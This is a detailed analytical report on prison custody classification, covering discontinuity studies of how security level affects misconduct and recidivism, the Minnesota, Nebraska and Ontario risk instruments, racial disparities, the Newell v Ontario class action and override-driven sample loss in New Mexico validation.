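A regression-discontinuity study compares people just above and just below a cut-off in a scoring system. California's rules send a man with 27 points and a man with 28 points to different security levels, although the two pose almost the same risk. If risk rises smoothly with the score, a sudden jump in misconduct at the cut-off must come from the placement.

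Overrides blur the comparison because some men below the line go to the higher level anyway. Researchers correct for this by dividing the change in misconduct at the line by the change in the chance of a higher placement. If crossing the line raises the chance of Level III by 60 percentage points and lowers the share of men with a misconduct report by 6 points, then Level III lowers that share by 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 points, among men whose placement depended on the score.

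The method works only if people cannot manipulate their scores to land on one side of the line and if nothing else about them changes abruptly there. It also measures the effect only near the line, so a finding about men with 28 points does not show what would happen to a man with 90 points in a dormitory.

### Maximum custody in California

The best-known evidence for suppression is Berk and de Leeuw's *An Evaluation of California's Inmate Classification System using a Regression Discontinuity Design* (1999). It used records for 1988 to 1996 to compare people who scored within two points of the line between Levels III and IV. Nearly 40 per cent of those just below the line had recorded misconduct, against about 30 per cent of those just above it.

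They then studied a sample admitted from January 1994 and added people sentenced under the state's new "three strikes" law, which gave a life sentence for a third serious felony. After allowing for score, Level IV placement roughly halved the odds of a misconduct report compared with the other three levels combined. Without the third-strikers, the reduction shrank to 11 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

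Berk and de Leeuw thought the most likely reason was a loss of statistical power, since 72 per cent of the third-strikers were at Level IV and few other people were. That explains the wide uncertainty, but the third-strikers may also have inflated the original estimate. Some joined the study late, so they had less time to collect reports. Berk and de Leeuw argued that controlling for the score dealt with this, and they checked the result on people admitted between 1988 and 1995, none of whom had been sentenced under the new law. Within each review period, when everyone had been at risk for a similar time, Level IV reduced the odds by 23 to 30 per cent, a smaller estimate that is probably more reliable.

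To test the effect of errors in the placement records, Berk and de Leeuw randomly switched some people between Level IV and the other levels. With 5 per cent switched, the estimated reduction in the odds fell from about half to about a third, and with 20 per cent switched it fell to 14 per cent. They judged that the real error rate was probably below 10 per cent.

The data from the later trial gave much larger estimates. In Berk's regression for the new form, Level IV cut the odds of misconduct by 95 per cent compared with Level I at the same score. By that equation, a person with 52 points would have an 84 per cent chance of misconduct at Level III and a 25 per cent chance at Level IV. This is hard to believe when the earlier comparison near the line found a gap of only ten percentage points. The equation assumes that the log odds of misconduct rise linearly with the score, even at scores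 where almost nobody lived outside Level IV. On the form California adopted after the trial, a 25-year sentence alone adds 50 points, and risk may not rise as steadily as the points do. If risk levels off, the equation will overstate how much misconduct Level IV prevents.

Tahamont re-examined this cut-off using records from 2008 and 2009, after the state had changed its form, and found no significant effect. In the study's widest sample, the share of men with a report was 1.4 percentage points higher at Level III than at Level IV, with a standard error of 3.8. Level IV could therefore have lowered the share by up to about 9 points, nearly as much as the gap in the older records. Time served also differed by one to three years between men on either side of the cut-off, which weakens the comparison. Maximum custody probably did suppress recorded misconduct in California in the 1990s, but it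 is unclear whether it still did so a decade later.

### Medium and close custody

Tahamont found that, for men near the cut-off between Levels II and III, placement at Level II instead of Level III raised the chance of a report by about 11 percentage points (standard error 4.3), even though men at Level III had more reports on average. Nearly all of the increase came from the least serious offences, for which the estimate was 9.5 points. The estimate for intermediate offences was 3 points, with a standard error as large as the estimate, and for the most serious offences it was close to zero.

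This could be suppression, since dormitories put more people together with less to do, and a man in a cell has fewer chances to gamble or trade. It could also be a difference in reporting. Tahamont cites a survey in which officers at Level III felt less safe than those at Level II and were more likely to suffer assault or injury at work. They may ignore a card game to avoid a confrontation or to keep their attention on something more serious. If so, stricter prisons may record less of the minor misconduct that officers see, contrary to the common assumption that a higher level always means more recording.

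The estimate has other weaknesses. Among men closest to the cut-off, the two sides differed by 12 percentage points in the share with a violent offence and by 1.6 years in time served. Those differences were smaller and not statistically significant when Tahamont included men further from the cut-off. The sample also left out men in segregation and secure housing units. Some had probably been sent there for serious misconduct at one of the levels under comparison, so leaving them out could hide an effect on the most serious misconduct. Tahamont also dropped the cut-off between Levels I and II, because the score hardly affected placement there. Officials often sent men with Level II scores to Level I, probably because they needed the labour.

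*Criminogenic Effects of the Prison Environment on Inmate Behavior* (Camp and Gaes, 2005) came closest to randomising the level itself. For 561 men in the California trial, the old form gave Level I and the new form gave Level III, so the random choice of form decided where each man went. In a published review of the study, Sutton reports that 297 went to Level I and 264 to Level III, and that about 62 per cent of each group had misconduct within two years. The two groups did not differ in serious misconduct either.

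That rate is about twice the rate for Level I as a whole, so these men seem to have been higher-risk before they arrived. Being placed in a calmer or stricter prison made little difference to their rate. With groups of this size, though, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The men were also unusual, since most people whose placement differed between the forms moved by only one level. Equal numbers of reports could also hide a real difference in behaviour, for example if Level III prevented some rule-breaking but officers there caught more of the rest.

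*Appropriate Classification of Prisoners* (Long, 2020), a dissertation on Ohio, supports the finding of little or no effect, though with a weaker design. It used records for 32,433 people admitted between 2014 and 2016. It matched people at different security levels who had similar scores and backgrounds, and it also used models that separated the characteristics of people from those of the prisons. Neither method consistently showed that a higher security level changed the rate of misconduct. However, matching can account only for recorded facts. If staff moved people up because of something they knew but did not record, those people would probably have had more misconduct anywhere, and that could hide a real reduction caused by higher security.

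### Violence in federal prisons

The strongest recent evidence that higher-security placement provokes misconduct concerns violence. Gwinn, Harer and Langan (2025), in *Effects of Prison Security Level on the Violent Misconduct*, studied people serving their first federal prison term. People just over the cut-off for medium security had higher rates of violent misconduct than people just under it, who qualified for low security. The same was true at the cut-off between medium and high security. They call this an "inflator effect".

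People were grouped by the custody level their score indicated, whether or not they were placed there. This prevents overrides from biasing the comparison, but it dilutes the effect because some people in both groups lived at the same level. Living at a higher level therefore probably has a larger effect than the measured difference. More detection is less likely to explain differences in recorded violence than in recorded gambling, since officers have less freedom to ignore an assault.

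This does not directly contradict the California results, because Tahamont's categories sort offences by severity without separating out violent ones, and the federal system has its own score, cut-offs and prisons. People can be less likely to gamble but more likely to fight at a stricter prison. But Tahamont found no sign that men near the Level III line had more intermediate or serious reports than similar men at Level II, so the federal effect may not hold everywhere.

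Which prison a man is sent to may affect his misconduct more than the prison's custody level does. Caceres Bravo (2024), in *The Effects of Prisons on Inmate Misconduct and Later Outcomes*, compared men who entered Pennsylvania's prisons in the same month between 2010 and 2020 with similar offences, sentences, custody levels and assessments. Being sent to a prison in the tenth that most increased misconduct, rather than the tenth that least increased it, roughly doubled a man's rate of minor misconduct. Data on men who later transferred between prisons supported these estimates, because their misconduct changed by about as much as the difference between the two prisons predicted.

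Overcrowding and the kinds of people a prison held, including their average sentence and the share with drug or sex offences, explained these differences, but security level did not. Caceres Bravo also says Tahamont found more minor infractions at higher security levels, but Tahamont found fewer.

These results complicate any test of a custody score. Two men with the same score and level can have very different records because one was sent to an overcrowded prison. Pennsylvania takes a man's home region into account when choosing his prison, so groups concentrated in different regions could end up with different records for that reason alone.

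### Effects after release

Arrests after release avoid one problem with disciplinary reports, because prison officers do not decide whom the police arrest. In an early draft of *Does Prison Harden Inmates?*, Chen and Shapiro (2002) studied people released from federal prisons in the first half of 1987 and followed them for three years. Among 950 people with usable records, those scoring just above the cut-off for low security were rearrested at about twice the daily rate of those just below it, who qualified for minimum security. People who had scores but lived in medical facilities instead of the general prison population showed no such jump, as one would expect if prison conditions caused the difference.

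The result depends on small numbers of people. Chen and Shapiro fitted a curve with several bends to a score measured in whole points, and they had too few people at the higher cut-offs to draw conclusions there. They published a later version as *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (2007). Tahamont summarizes that version more cautiously, saying that harsher conditions did not reduce crime after release and may have increased it.

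The California trial adds stronger evidence on this point. *Unintended Consequences* (Gaes and Camp, 2009) compared the men whom the two forms had placed differently and found that those sent to Level III were more likely to return to prison than those sent to Level I. The two groups had broken the rules equally often inside prison, so placement may have changed something that disciplinary records did not capture. A discontinuity study by Lerman (2009), also in California, suggests that this might be gang ties, since men just above the cutoff for Level III had more friends in gangs than men just below it.

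It is harder to say how firmly to rely on these findings. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman, 2017) reviewed research with strong designs, including both of these recidivism studies. Roodman obtained the data and code for eight studies in the review, found significant statistical problems in seven and substantially reinterpreted four. A Swedish study, *Associations between prisons and recidivism*, shows how easily selection can look like an effect of prison. Among medium-security prisons, all but one had reoffending rates 22 to 98 per cent higher than the comparison prison. When the researchers compared the same people after stays in different prisons, all but one of the differences disappeared. The study compared prisons within each security level, so it does not refute the findings about moving between levels.

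### Predictions that defeat or confirm themselves

To decide on a custody level, staff need to know how a person would behave with less control, but they can later observe only how the person behaved under the level they chose. If placement affects conduct, these are different, and a validation study that treats them as the same can mistake a good score for a bad one or the reverse.

In the invented figures below, risk means the percentage of people who would have misconduct if everyone lived at the lower level.

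| Placement effect | Risk below the cut-off | Risk above the cut-off | Recorded below | Recorded above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher level halves misconduct | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Higher level raises misconduct by half | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

In the top row the score is right, since people above the line are twice as risky. But the higher level prevents half of their misconduct, so in the records the score looks useless and the people above the line look over-classified. In the bottom row the score is wrong, because both groups pose the same risk. But placement at the higher level causes the extra misconduct that the score predicted, so the score seems justified. More thorough recording at the higher level would produce the same figures without any change in behaviour.

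The effect of placement on conduct can distort evidence that an instrument over-classifies one group. Suppose officials' past decisions have too often put Black people above the cutoff for a higher custody level. If that level suppresses misconduct, their records will be cleaner than they would have been at the lower level, and comparing them with people held there will exaggerate the over-classification. If it provokes misconduct, the comparison will hide the over-classification. Suppression also weakens the feedback loop between reviews, because a cleaner record helps a wrongly placed person return to a lower level.

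The evidence suggests that placement above California's maximum-security line in the 1990s reduced most types of misconduct. In the older records, people just above the line had less misconduct than people just below it, so a researcher who ignored the effect of placement could conclude that the score ranked people backwards. At the line between medium and close custody, the evidence suggests that higher placement reduced only minor reports, and part of that drop may reflect what officers choose to write up. A study there that counted every report equally would make men placed at the lower level look riskier than they were.

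In federal prisons, the evidence favours the view that higher-security placement provokes violence at the cut-offs between low and medium and between medium and high. Higher-security placement also seems to increase crime after release, but only at the federal cut-off between minimum and low and in the comparison of Levels I and III in California. This matters especially for the federal score, which Harer and Langan helped to refine before they worked on the 2025 study, because its designers built it to predict misconduct in prison. If its cut-offs send people to places that make them more violent, testing the score against violent incidents will count some of the harm done by placement as evidence that the score works.

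## Instruments fitted to recorded misconduct: Minnesota and Ontario

Canada's reclassification scales copied staff decisions, along with any flaws in them. The usual remedy is to fit the instrument to people's later conduct, so that a fact counts only if it helps predict that conduct. Minnesota's prisons have done this since June 2024 with the Minnesota Severe and Frequent Estimate for Discipline (MnSafeD), a set of statistical models that score people without any rating from a caseworker. Ontario's jails have used a similar tool, reportedly by the same designer, since 2021. In both places, the only conduct the designer could use was misconduct recorded by staff.

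### The outcome Minnesota predicts

Grant Duwe, research director at the Minnesota Department of Corrections, designed the models to pick out a small group. About 10 per cent of the state's prisoners accounted for most disciplinary infractions and all of the violent ones. The models therefore predict "severe and frequent misconduct" over the next six months, when the next scoring falls due, or until release if that comes sooner. A person meets the definition in any of three ways:

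- five or more discipline convictions, which are guilty findings under prison rules;
- three or more discipline convictions that brought a segregation penalty;
- one or more convictions for violence against staff or other prisoners.

A single violent conviction is enough to meet the definition, so the people who meet it necessarily account for all the recorded violence. The finding is informative only in showing that so few people also account for most of the other infractions.

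Someone with two convictions, one of them violent, meets the definition, but someone with four non-violent convictions, two of which led to segregation, does not. If officials had imposed segregation for one more of the four, the same conduct would have counted as severe and frequent misconduct. The target therefore still depends on a staff decision, though one about punishment rather than custody level.

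### From prison records to a score

*The Development and Validation of a Classification System Predicting Severe and Frequent Prison Misconduct* (2020) describes Duwe's first version, which used records of 35,506 men and 3,849 women who left Minnesota prisons between 2006 and 2011. Duwe fitted twelve models to releases up to 2009 and tested them on the rest. Each model covered six months of a sentence, and together they covered four years for men and two for women. Their average AUC was .836 for men and .832 for women.

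Before the launch, the department cut the twelve models to six, three for each sex, because a simpler design was easier to build into its computer system. It also enlarged the data to 102,562 releases between 2006 and 2021, fitted the new models to releases up to 2016, and tested them on later ones.

Each model is a regularised logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

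Here p is the chance of severe and frequent misconduct, each x is a fact on file, and each b is the weight on that fact. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, which reduces the model's reliance on patterns that arose by chance in one set of records. To choose the facts, the designers added predictors one at a time for as long as each improved the model significantly. They then drew 1,000 random resamples of the data and kept a predictor only if it was significant in at least 70 per cent of them. (This is also called bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to Dawes's method of copying a judge.) Under this procedure, a fact such as offence severity gets points only if it helps predict misconduct, not for reasons of policy or public opinion.

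| Model | When it applies | Main facts used |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Day of admission | Criminal history, offence type, earlier prison misconduct, education, mental health, age, time until the next scoring or release; for men, also gang involvement and marital status |
| Six-month | First reassessment | Misconduct since admission, offence type, earlier convictions, age, length of the period; for men, also time without work or a programme |
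| Recurring | Every six months after the first year | Recent conduct in prison, including whether the person has gone without a discipline conviction |

The recurring model contains no criminal history, so a harsh charging decision or an old conviction stops adding to the score once someone has been in prison for a year. The points forms in Canada and Pennsylvania carry more of the past forward. Those earlier facts can still affect the recurring score indirectly if they led to the person being placed in a prison where misconduct reports are more common.

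Programmes are scarcer in Minnesota's close and maximum prisons, so the men's item for time without work or a programme can count a man's placement against him at his first reassessment. Canada's items on pay and absences can have the same effect. Minnesota's intake and six-month models for men also use gang involvement, a label that staff apply. At six months, gang involvement raised predicted risk only for men who had never been in prison before.

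Software takes all the facts from the state's criminal history database and the department's own records, and staff can produce a new score in under ten seconds. Automation removes the disagreement between scorers that affected Pennsylvania's form, but it cannot remove disagreement among the officers and officials whose decisions are recorded in the database.

The models then convert each probability into a percentile by comparing it with the probabilities of people in the test data. A man with a 20 per cent chance at intake scores 89, because 89 per cent of men had a lower chance. A woman with the same chance scores 62. The department prefers percentiles because they are more stable than raw probabilities, since the rate of severe and frequent misconduct differs between the sexes and between the three kinds of assessment.

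That choice affects custody as well as presentation. If a prison system set its line for close custody at the 80th percentile, roughly a fifth of men and a fifth of women would score above it, whatever their actual risk. The man in the example would be in close custody and the woman would not, although both are equally likely to cause serious trouble. Minnesota holds women in a separate prison, and the designers wanted to avoid over-classifying them, which often happens when women are scored on tools built for men. Still, the size of the high-risk group is partly a planning decision, as it was for Canada's Custody Rating Scale.

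### The 2025 revalidation

*Advancing the Prediction of Prison Misconduct*, published in *Crime & Delinquency* in November 2025, was the first test of the models in use. It covers the first 8,631 scored people whose follow-up ended before January 2025 (8,007 men and 624 women). Of the 8,631, 14 per cent went on to have severe and frequent misconduct.

| Group, model or outcome | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everyone | .84 |
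| Men | .85 |
| Women | .71 |
| Intake model | .71 |
| Six-month model | .90 |
| Recurring model | .86 |
| Everyone, any misconduct as the outcome | .78 |

The intake result is close to the .70 that Canada's Custody Rating Scale reached for men, though the outcomes and follow-up periods differ. At admission, when the file holds mostly criminal history and background, modern fitting on a hundred thousand releases may improve little on a points form from 1987. The six-month and recurring models, however, do far better than the roughly .60 that Canada's revised men's reclassification scale reached for disciplinary charges.

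Some of that advantage probably comes from knowing how long each person would be observed. The intake and six-month models use the length of the coming period as a predictor. A man with two weeks left is very unlikely to get five convictions, so ranking him low is easy and gives staff little help in deciding where to house him. The study probably also includes many short periods, because scoring began in June 2024. Only people scored in the first weeks could complete six months before January 2025, and people scored later were included only if they left prison before then.

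The study also reports that the models classified 85 per cent of people correctly, when a predicted chance of at least 50 per cent counted as a forecast of severe and frequent misconduct. But 86 per cent of people had no such misconduct, so forecasting none for everyone would have been right slightly more often. The measure of calibration was the root mean square error, which summarises the distance between each predicted chance and what happened. It was 0.35, and giving every prisoner the same 14 per cent chance would have produced the same error (√(0.14 × 0.86) ≈ 0.35).

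The models therefore ranked people well, but their probabilities were, on average, no closer to the outcomes than a single guess applied to everyone. A well-calibrated model with an AUC of .84 should do better than that, so many of the probabilities were probably too high or too low. The error doesn't show in percentile scores, which keep only the ranking. It would matter if the department used the probabilities to decide how many close-custody beds it needs or to tell a prisoner how risky he is.

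### Race in the revalidation

Black and Native American people had severe and frequent misconduct more often than white, Hispanic and Asian people, among both men and women. The models ranked Native American people less accurately than average. To test for bias, the study used twelve logistic regressions to predict the outcome from both the score and race or ethnicity. If the score treated the groups evenly, adding race or ethnicity to the score should not improve the prediction.

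No race or ethnicity variable was statistically significant in any of the twelve regressions, and the study concludes that the instrument has predictive parity. The score was the only significant predictor in ten of them. But in the other two, the score was not significant either, although it is a strong predictor overall. A sample too small to detect the effect of the score is also too small to rule out an effect of race. These two regressions probably concerned women. If women met the definition at the overall rate, fewer than 90 of the 624 did, and the study divided them among three models and five racial or ethnic groups.

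The evidence for men is much firmer, but parity in this sense is compatible with unequal scores. If race adds nothing to the prediction once the score is known, and Black and Native American men have more recorded misconduct, their scores must also be higher on average, and a larger share of them will reach any given cut-off for close or maximum custody. Whether those placements are warranted depends on whether misconduct is recorded evenly across racial groups, because a null race effect can also appear when the same recording bias affects both the score and the outcome.

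### How much depends on who writes the report

Minnesota's definition requires several convictions on two of its three routes, so a single unfair report cannot by itself put anyone in the high-risk group unless it alleges violence. The same requirement increases the effect of a steady difference between officers. The invented figures below compare two wings where the men behave identically, but staff act against 20 per cent of incidents in one and 30 per cent in the other.

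| Conduct of each man over six months | What staff decide | Men meeting the definition, 20 per cent wing | Men meeting the definition, 30 per cent wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minor breaches | Whether each leads to a conviction | 3 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Four convictions | Whether each brings segregation | 3 per cent | 8 per cent |
| One scuffle | Whether it leads to a violence conviction | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |

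In every row, staff on the stricter wing act one and a half times as often. Men on that wing meet the definition one and a half times as often through violence, about three times as often through segregation penalties, and more than four times as often through minor breaches. If officers wrote up one racial group one and a half times as readily for the same minor conduct, the target would contain the more than fourfold gap. A model fitted to that target would give weight to facts in the file that predict the gap, and earlier discipline convictions would predict it very well.

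There are two possible reasons why the AUC rises from .71 at intake to .86 or more once prison records are available. People who broke the rules last year tend to break them again this year, and people whom officers watched and wrote up last year tend to be watched and written up again, especially if they stay on the same wing. Either pattern makes past disciplinary convictions predict future ones. Caceres Bravo found that some Pennsylvania prisons roughly doubled a man's rate of minor misconduct, which suggests that the second reason could be substantial. If a model does not account for the prison, the prison's effect on a man's record will become part of his score, and he will keep that score when he moves.

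Violence should be harder for staff to ignore or invent than other misconduct, which is the best argument for giving it so much weight in the target. But not all recorded violence leaves an injury. The Government of Ontario's *Data collection and information reporting*, part of an independent review of the province's jails, found that threats were the largest category of reported incidents by prisoners against staff in 2017, ahead of attempted assaults and physical assaults. At Toronto South Detention Centre, 26 per cent of reported violent incidents against staff were threats and 20 per cent were attempted assaults. Two officers who hear the same words in an argument can reasonably disagree about whether the words were a threat.

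Records also leave out some violence. Ombudsman Ontario's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) describes a prisoner who complained after a fight with a man he had fought before. Staff should have kept the two in separate units, but the earlier fights had not been properly entered in the tracking system. In the Government of Ontario's *Actionable factors contributing to unsafe conditions in Ontario corrections custody facilities*, an expert panel on deaths in the province's jails described "a striking gap" between official accounts of life on the units and what prisoners and families reported. The panel found that the main database was often incomplete or unverified, partly because many staff could not use it.

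This evidence shows that records are uneven, but not that they are uneven by race. New York's Inspector General reported in 2022 that Black people in the state's prisons received misbehaviour reports at a higher rate than white people. Minnesota's figures for severe and frequent misconduct have the same pattern. Biased reporting would produce a gap like this, but so would a difference in conduct, perhaps because one group is younger or lives in more violent units. The gap is a reason to examine how officers use their discretion, but it is a poor measure of how biased their reporting is.

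If one group's excess convictions are concentrated in offences that depend on the officer's account, such as insolence, and not in those that leave other evidence, such as a failed drug test, biased reporting becomes a more likely explanation. MnSafeD's target makes that comparison difficult because five convictions of any kind meet it.

### Nebraska's separate outcomes and staff adjustments

Nebraska's 2016 instrument predicts different kinds of misconduct separately. Hamilton and Kigerl fitted models to three outcomes over six months: any violent infraction; any non-violent infraction of the most serious class, or five of the middle class; and ten or more of the least serious class. The instrument places people in one of four categories: High Violent, High Serious, Moderate and Low. Staff can therefore tell whether a high rating refers to assaults or to many less serious reports, which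 they cannot tell from Minnesota's single probability.

They considered 66 possible items and used records from 1991 to 2015. The records covered 9,072 men and 1,582 women at admission, and 35,098 later assessments of men and 2,449 of women. Their time-to-event models estimate how long people go before an infraction, so someone who leaves after two months contributes two months of evidence. This method deals with short stays more directly than using the length of the period as a predictor.

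The state already had an instrument fitted to infractions. Patricia Hardyman had updated its forms in 2005 using two outcomes, any infraction and violent infractions, but from a small sample. Hamilton and Kigerl found that many staff did not know the forms were meant to predict misconduct. They also found that about 40 per cent of people ended up at a custody level other than the one their score indicated, so custody levels often did not follow predicted conduct.

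The staff panel that reviewed Hamilton and Kigerl's draft instrument used it to classify current prisoners and pointed out problems with its items, scoring, wording and overrides. Hamilton and Kigerl then validated the revised version.

The panel's changes put staff judgement back into an instrument after statistical methods had removed it. The panel may correct for flaws in the data, such as an item that officers record differently from prison to prison. It may also restore an item because staff have always considered it important, which is how several poor predictors stayed on the older consensus forms. Testing the altered version against infractions guards against a large loss of accuracy but could easily miss a small bias introduced to win users' trust. Even if the prediction is sound, old placement habits can survive when the department converts a High Serious rating into a custody level.

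### SAFER in Ontario's jails

Ontario runs the jails that hold people awaiting trial or serving short sentences. The province began piloting its tool, the Security Assessment for Evaluating Risk (SAFER), in spring 2021 at two institutions in Thunder Bay and one in Toronto, according to CBC News' *Inmates, advocates sounding the alarm about pilot program at Toronto East Detention Centre*. Most of the province's jails now use it.

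The fullest account of SAFER comes from The Breach, a Canadian news outlet that obtained the ministry's internal training documents. The documents name Duwe as the designer. According to them, an external researcher used ten years of prisoners' data, including criminal charges and misconduct reports, to identify factors that predict "violent and/or frequent misconducts". SAFER gives each person a score from 0 to 100, which indicates minimum, medium or maximum security. The method described closely resembles Minnesota's, but Ontario has not published the items, the weights, the exact target or any validation results.

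Security level affects daily life immediately. A man at Toronto East told CBC News that his time outside his cell fell from several hours a day to two when the jail put him in maximum. The partner of a man in another jail told The Breach that maximum allowed one video visit a week, compared with two in-person visits behind glass in medium. According to the Government of Ontario's *Inmate information guide adult correctional facilities*, security level also affects privileges, programmes, work and temporary absences.

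There is a case for SAFER. The expert panel on deaths in custody found that Ontario had built its jails almost entirely for maximum security, although few people in them faced charges for violence. The panel welcomed SAFER as an innovative way to assess risk but noted concerns about unequal application. The president of the correctional officers' union told CBC News that SAFER helps staff manage their resources and lets people in minimum and medium units feel safer. If nearly everyone would otherwise be treated as maximum security, even a biased score could move many people, including many Black people, to a lower level.

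More than four in five people in Ontario's jails are awaiting trial. SAFER's designer used criminal charges, but it is unclear whether a serious charge raises the score of someone no court has convicted. The Ontario Human Rights Commission examined Toronto police data from 2013 to 2017 and found that police charged Black people at a disproportionately high rate. Prosecutors or courts also withdrew Black people's charges disproportionately often, and their cases were less likely to end in conviction. If SAFER counts charges, the same number of charges is weaker evidence of past offending for a Black person in Toronto than for a white person there.

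### The ministry's warning and its remedy

The ministry anticipated part of this problem. Its training documents acknowledge that "Indigenous and racialized individuals face systemic discrimination in our justice system", and conclude that tools like SAFER would probably add to the overrepresentation of Indigenous people in maximum security. They also assert that SAFER predicts misconduct as accurately for Indigenous and racialised people as for others. As in Minnesota, both claims can be true, because a score can predict recorded misconduct equally well for two groups and still place far more of one group in maximum security if that group has more recorded misconduct.

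The ministry's remedy is to require staff to review an Indigenous person's score when it falls in the lowest part of the maximum range, and they may then choose a lower level. This review can miss the people whose records contain the most bias. Suppose maximum starts at 70 and the review covers scores from 70 to 75. A woman who should score 68, but whose record contains unfair charges that add 5 points, scores 73 and gets a review. If the unfair charges add 12 points, she scores 80 and doesn't get one.

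It also relies on staff to use it. Native Inmate Liaison Officers are supposed to meet Indigenous people at admission and consider how colonialism has affected their families. In April 2024, Ombudsman Ontario received 195 complaints that people at Central North Correctional Centre could not see a liaison officer, and a year later the jail still had none.

Black people have no equivalent review. According to the training documents, the ministry is still considering whether other groups need one. Staff may move someone up a level if they believe that person belongs to a gang. Nana Yanful, a human rights lawyer, told The Breach about clients whom police had linked to gangs because of the neighbourhood they lived in.

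### Complaints about the score

Scot Wortley, a criminologist at the University of Toronto, analysed government data for 2022 to 2025 and found that Black people made up nearly 27 per cent of those in maximum security, against 5.4 per cent of Ontario's population. White people made up about 41 per cent of those in maximum security and 63.3 per cent of the population. These figures reflect everything that happens before a score, including arrest, charging and the refusal of bail, so they do not show what SAFER adds. Comparing people already in jail is more informative. Over 16 months in 2024 and 2025, SAFER placed Black women in maximum security at more than twice the rate of white women. That difference could still reflect conduct, charges or the way officers record misconduct.

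Prisoners have also complained that they cannot tell how to lower their scores. A recent Ombudsman report counted 126 complaints about SAFER, according to The Breach. Staff told some people that taking part in programmes would help, but there was no information about which ones. Frequent lockdowns make this advice harder to follow because they stop programmes. Men in maximum security told CBC News that their scores stayed the same or rose despite good behaviour, and that reviews came late.

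If SAFER works as Minnesota's models do, a rise in a prisoner's score without new misconduct may not be an error. When he moves from the intake model to the six-month model, different facts count, and his score reflects his rank among a different set of people. A longer time until release can also raise the chance of a misconduct report. A prisoner who sees only a number cannot tell such a change from a mistake in his file. The partner of the man in the other jail told The Breach that the man had been asking for his score for about a month without receiving it.

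### The class action

Two law firms have sued the province on behalf of Black prisoners. Goldblatt Partners' *Newell v Ontario* (2026) summarises the claim, which a court issued on 19 February 2025. The claim alleges that SAFER puts Black people in medium and maximum security at significantly higher rates than others, in breach of the equality guarantee in section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It seeks damages for every Black person the tool has assigned to either level.

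The class excludes any time a person spent at a level because staff used their discretion to raise or lower the score, which focuses the case on the tool. If SAFER rates a man medium and staff move him to maximum because they suspect gang membership, his time in maximum falls outside the claim, even if the suspicion was unfair. Ontario adopted measures to reduce the tool's effect on Indigenous people and women, and according to the claim it could have done the same for Black people. The ministry's training documents are likely to be useful evidence, since they show that it expected unequal results and knew of a way to reduce them.

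Caitlin Leach, a lawyer on the case, told The Breach that the claim focuses on SAFER's results because the ministry has not disclosed exactly how the tool works. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove which item or weight causes the disparity, and equal accuracy across groups would not directly answer the claim, although the province might use it to argue that the disparity is justified.

The province's position appears mainly in the training documents, which describe SAFER as a predictor of misconduct that works equally well across groups and reduces violence and staff stress injuries. The Breach asked the ministry for evidence of these benefits and of the tool's accuracy but received no reply. Duwe did not answer its questions either. The ministry is reviewing the rollout, but jails continue to use the tool. On 28 April 2027 the Ontario Superior Court will hear the motion to certify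 the case as a class action. The ruling on that motion will not decide whether SAFER discriminates.

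## Overrides and the people left out of validation studies

The Ontario claim excludes any time a person spent at a level that staff chose over the one the score indicated. Researchers who validate a classification instrument often do something similar. They want to know how people behave at the level the instrument recommended, so they drop anyone whom an override sent elsewhere. If overrides are rare, this removes few records. In New Mexico it removed about half of the records, and the people dropped differed from those who remained in the sample.

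### New Mexico's shrinking sample

In 1999 the killing of a guard at New Mexico's Santa Rosa prison set off a riot. An independent review found that the corrections department had wrongly housed high-risk prisoners and gang members there in medium security, according to the state Legislative Finance Committee's *Inmate Classification* (2020). The department then redesigned its scoring forms with advice from James Austin and wrote formal rules for overrides. The new forms came into use in 2003.

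Severson and colleagues tested those forms two decades later, starting with 12,455 people who were admitted between 2015 and 2021 and had an initial score. They removed duplicate records, people released within six months, and everyone whose custody level differed from the scored one, which left 4,915 people. The same steps cut the reclassification group from 13,268 people to 7,904. Overrides made 52 per cent of initial records and 42 per cent of reclassification records ineligible. The study classed nearly all of those overrides as mandatory, a type that can only raise a person's custody level.

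The loss of records varied widely by scored level. The table combines initial and reclassification records and is calculated from the study's counts of overridden and retained records at each level. Level I is the least restrictive.

| Scored level | Records overridden | Records kept | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 15,255 | 3,613 | 81% |
| II | 7,081 | 13,255 | 35% |
| III | 1,827 | 13,882 | 12% |
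| IV | 3,230 | 3,915 | 45% |

Four out of five records with a Level I score dropped out, so only 8 per cent of the men's initial records in the study were scored at Level I. A later report suggests that this share is unusually low. *Snapshot Analysis of The New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* (Severson, 2024) covered everyone in the state's prisons on 14 February 2024. Of the men still on an initial score, 59 per cent had scored at Level I, but hardly any were housed at that level. Among men and women together, 65 per cent of those on an initial score had scored at Level I and 4 per cent were placed there.

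Override rates were also higher in that one-day count, at 76 per cent after initial classification and 58 per cent after reclassification. This is probably partly because a count on a single day includes more people with long sentences, whom the rules on time to release push upward.

### How well the forms predicted misconduct

Severson and colleagues counted guilty findings in the six months after each scoring. General misconduct meant any finding, and serious violent misconduct meant only the worst assaults and similar offences. The table gives AUCs for the people who remained in the study.

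| Group | Initial form: general | Initial form: serious violent | Reclassification: general | Reclassification: serious violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | .58 | .59 | .56 | .60 |
| Women | .60 | .65 | .70 | .71 |

The study's conclusion that the reclassification form performs well holds for women, but men made up 87 per cent of the sample, and their figures are only "fair" by the study's own benchmark. The reclassification form predicted men's general misconduct slightly less well than the initial form, even though it counts recent conduct in prison.

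The missing records may have lowered these figures. Of the men who scored at Level I on admission and stayed there, 27 per cent had misconduct, compared with 55 per cent at Level III. An AUC rises when a sample includes many people at clearly different levels of risk, and the overrides had removed most of the people at the low end. If those people would have behaved as well at Level I as the ones who stayed, the initial form ranks New Mexico's prisoners better than an AUC of .58 suggests. This cannot be checked from the study's data, because they did not live at Level I.

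### Selective labels

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome attached to each case, and labels are selective when someone's decision determines which outcomes are observed. In New Mexico, records can show whether a man with a Level I score would break the rules at Level I only if staff and policy left him there.

This distorts a validation study in two ways. The sample no longer resembles the population that the form scores, as the near-absence of Level I shows. The missing people are also not a random group, because the department's own rules and staff decisions excluded them. A validated score is supposed to constrain judgements like these, yet the study tests the score only on people whose placement matched it.

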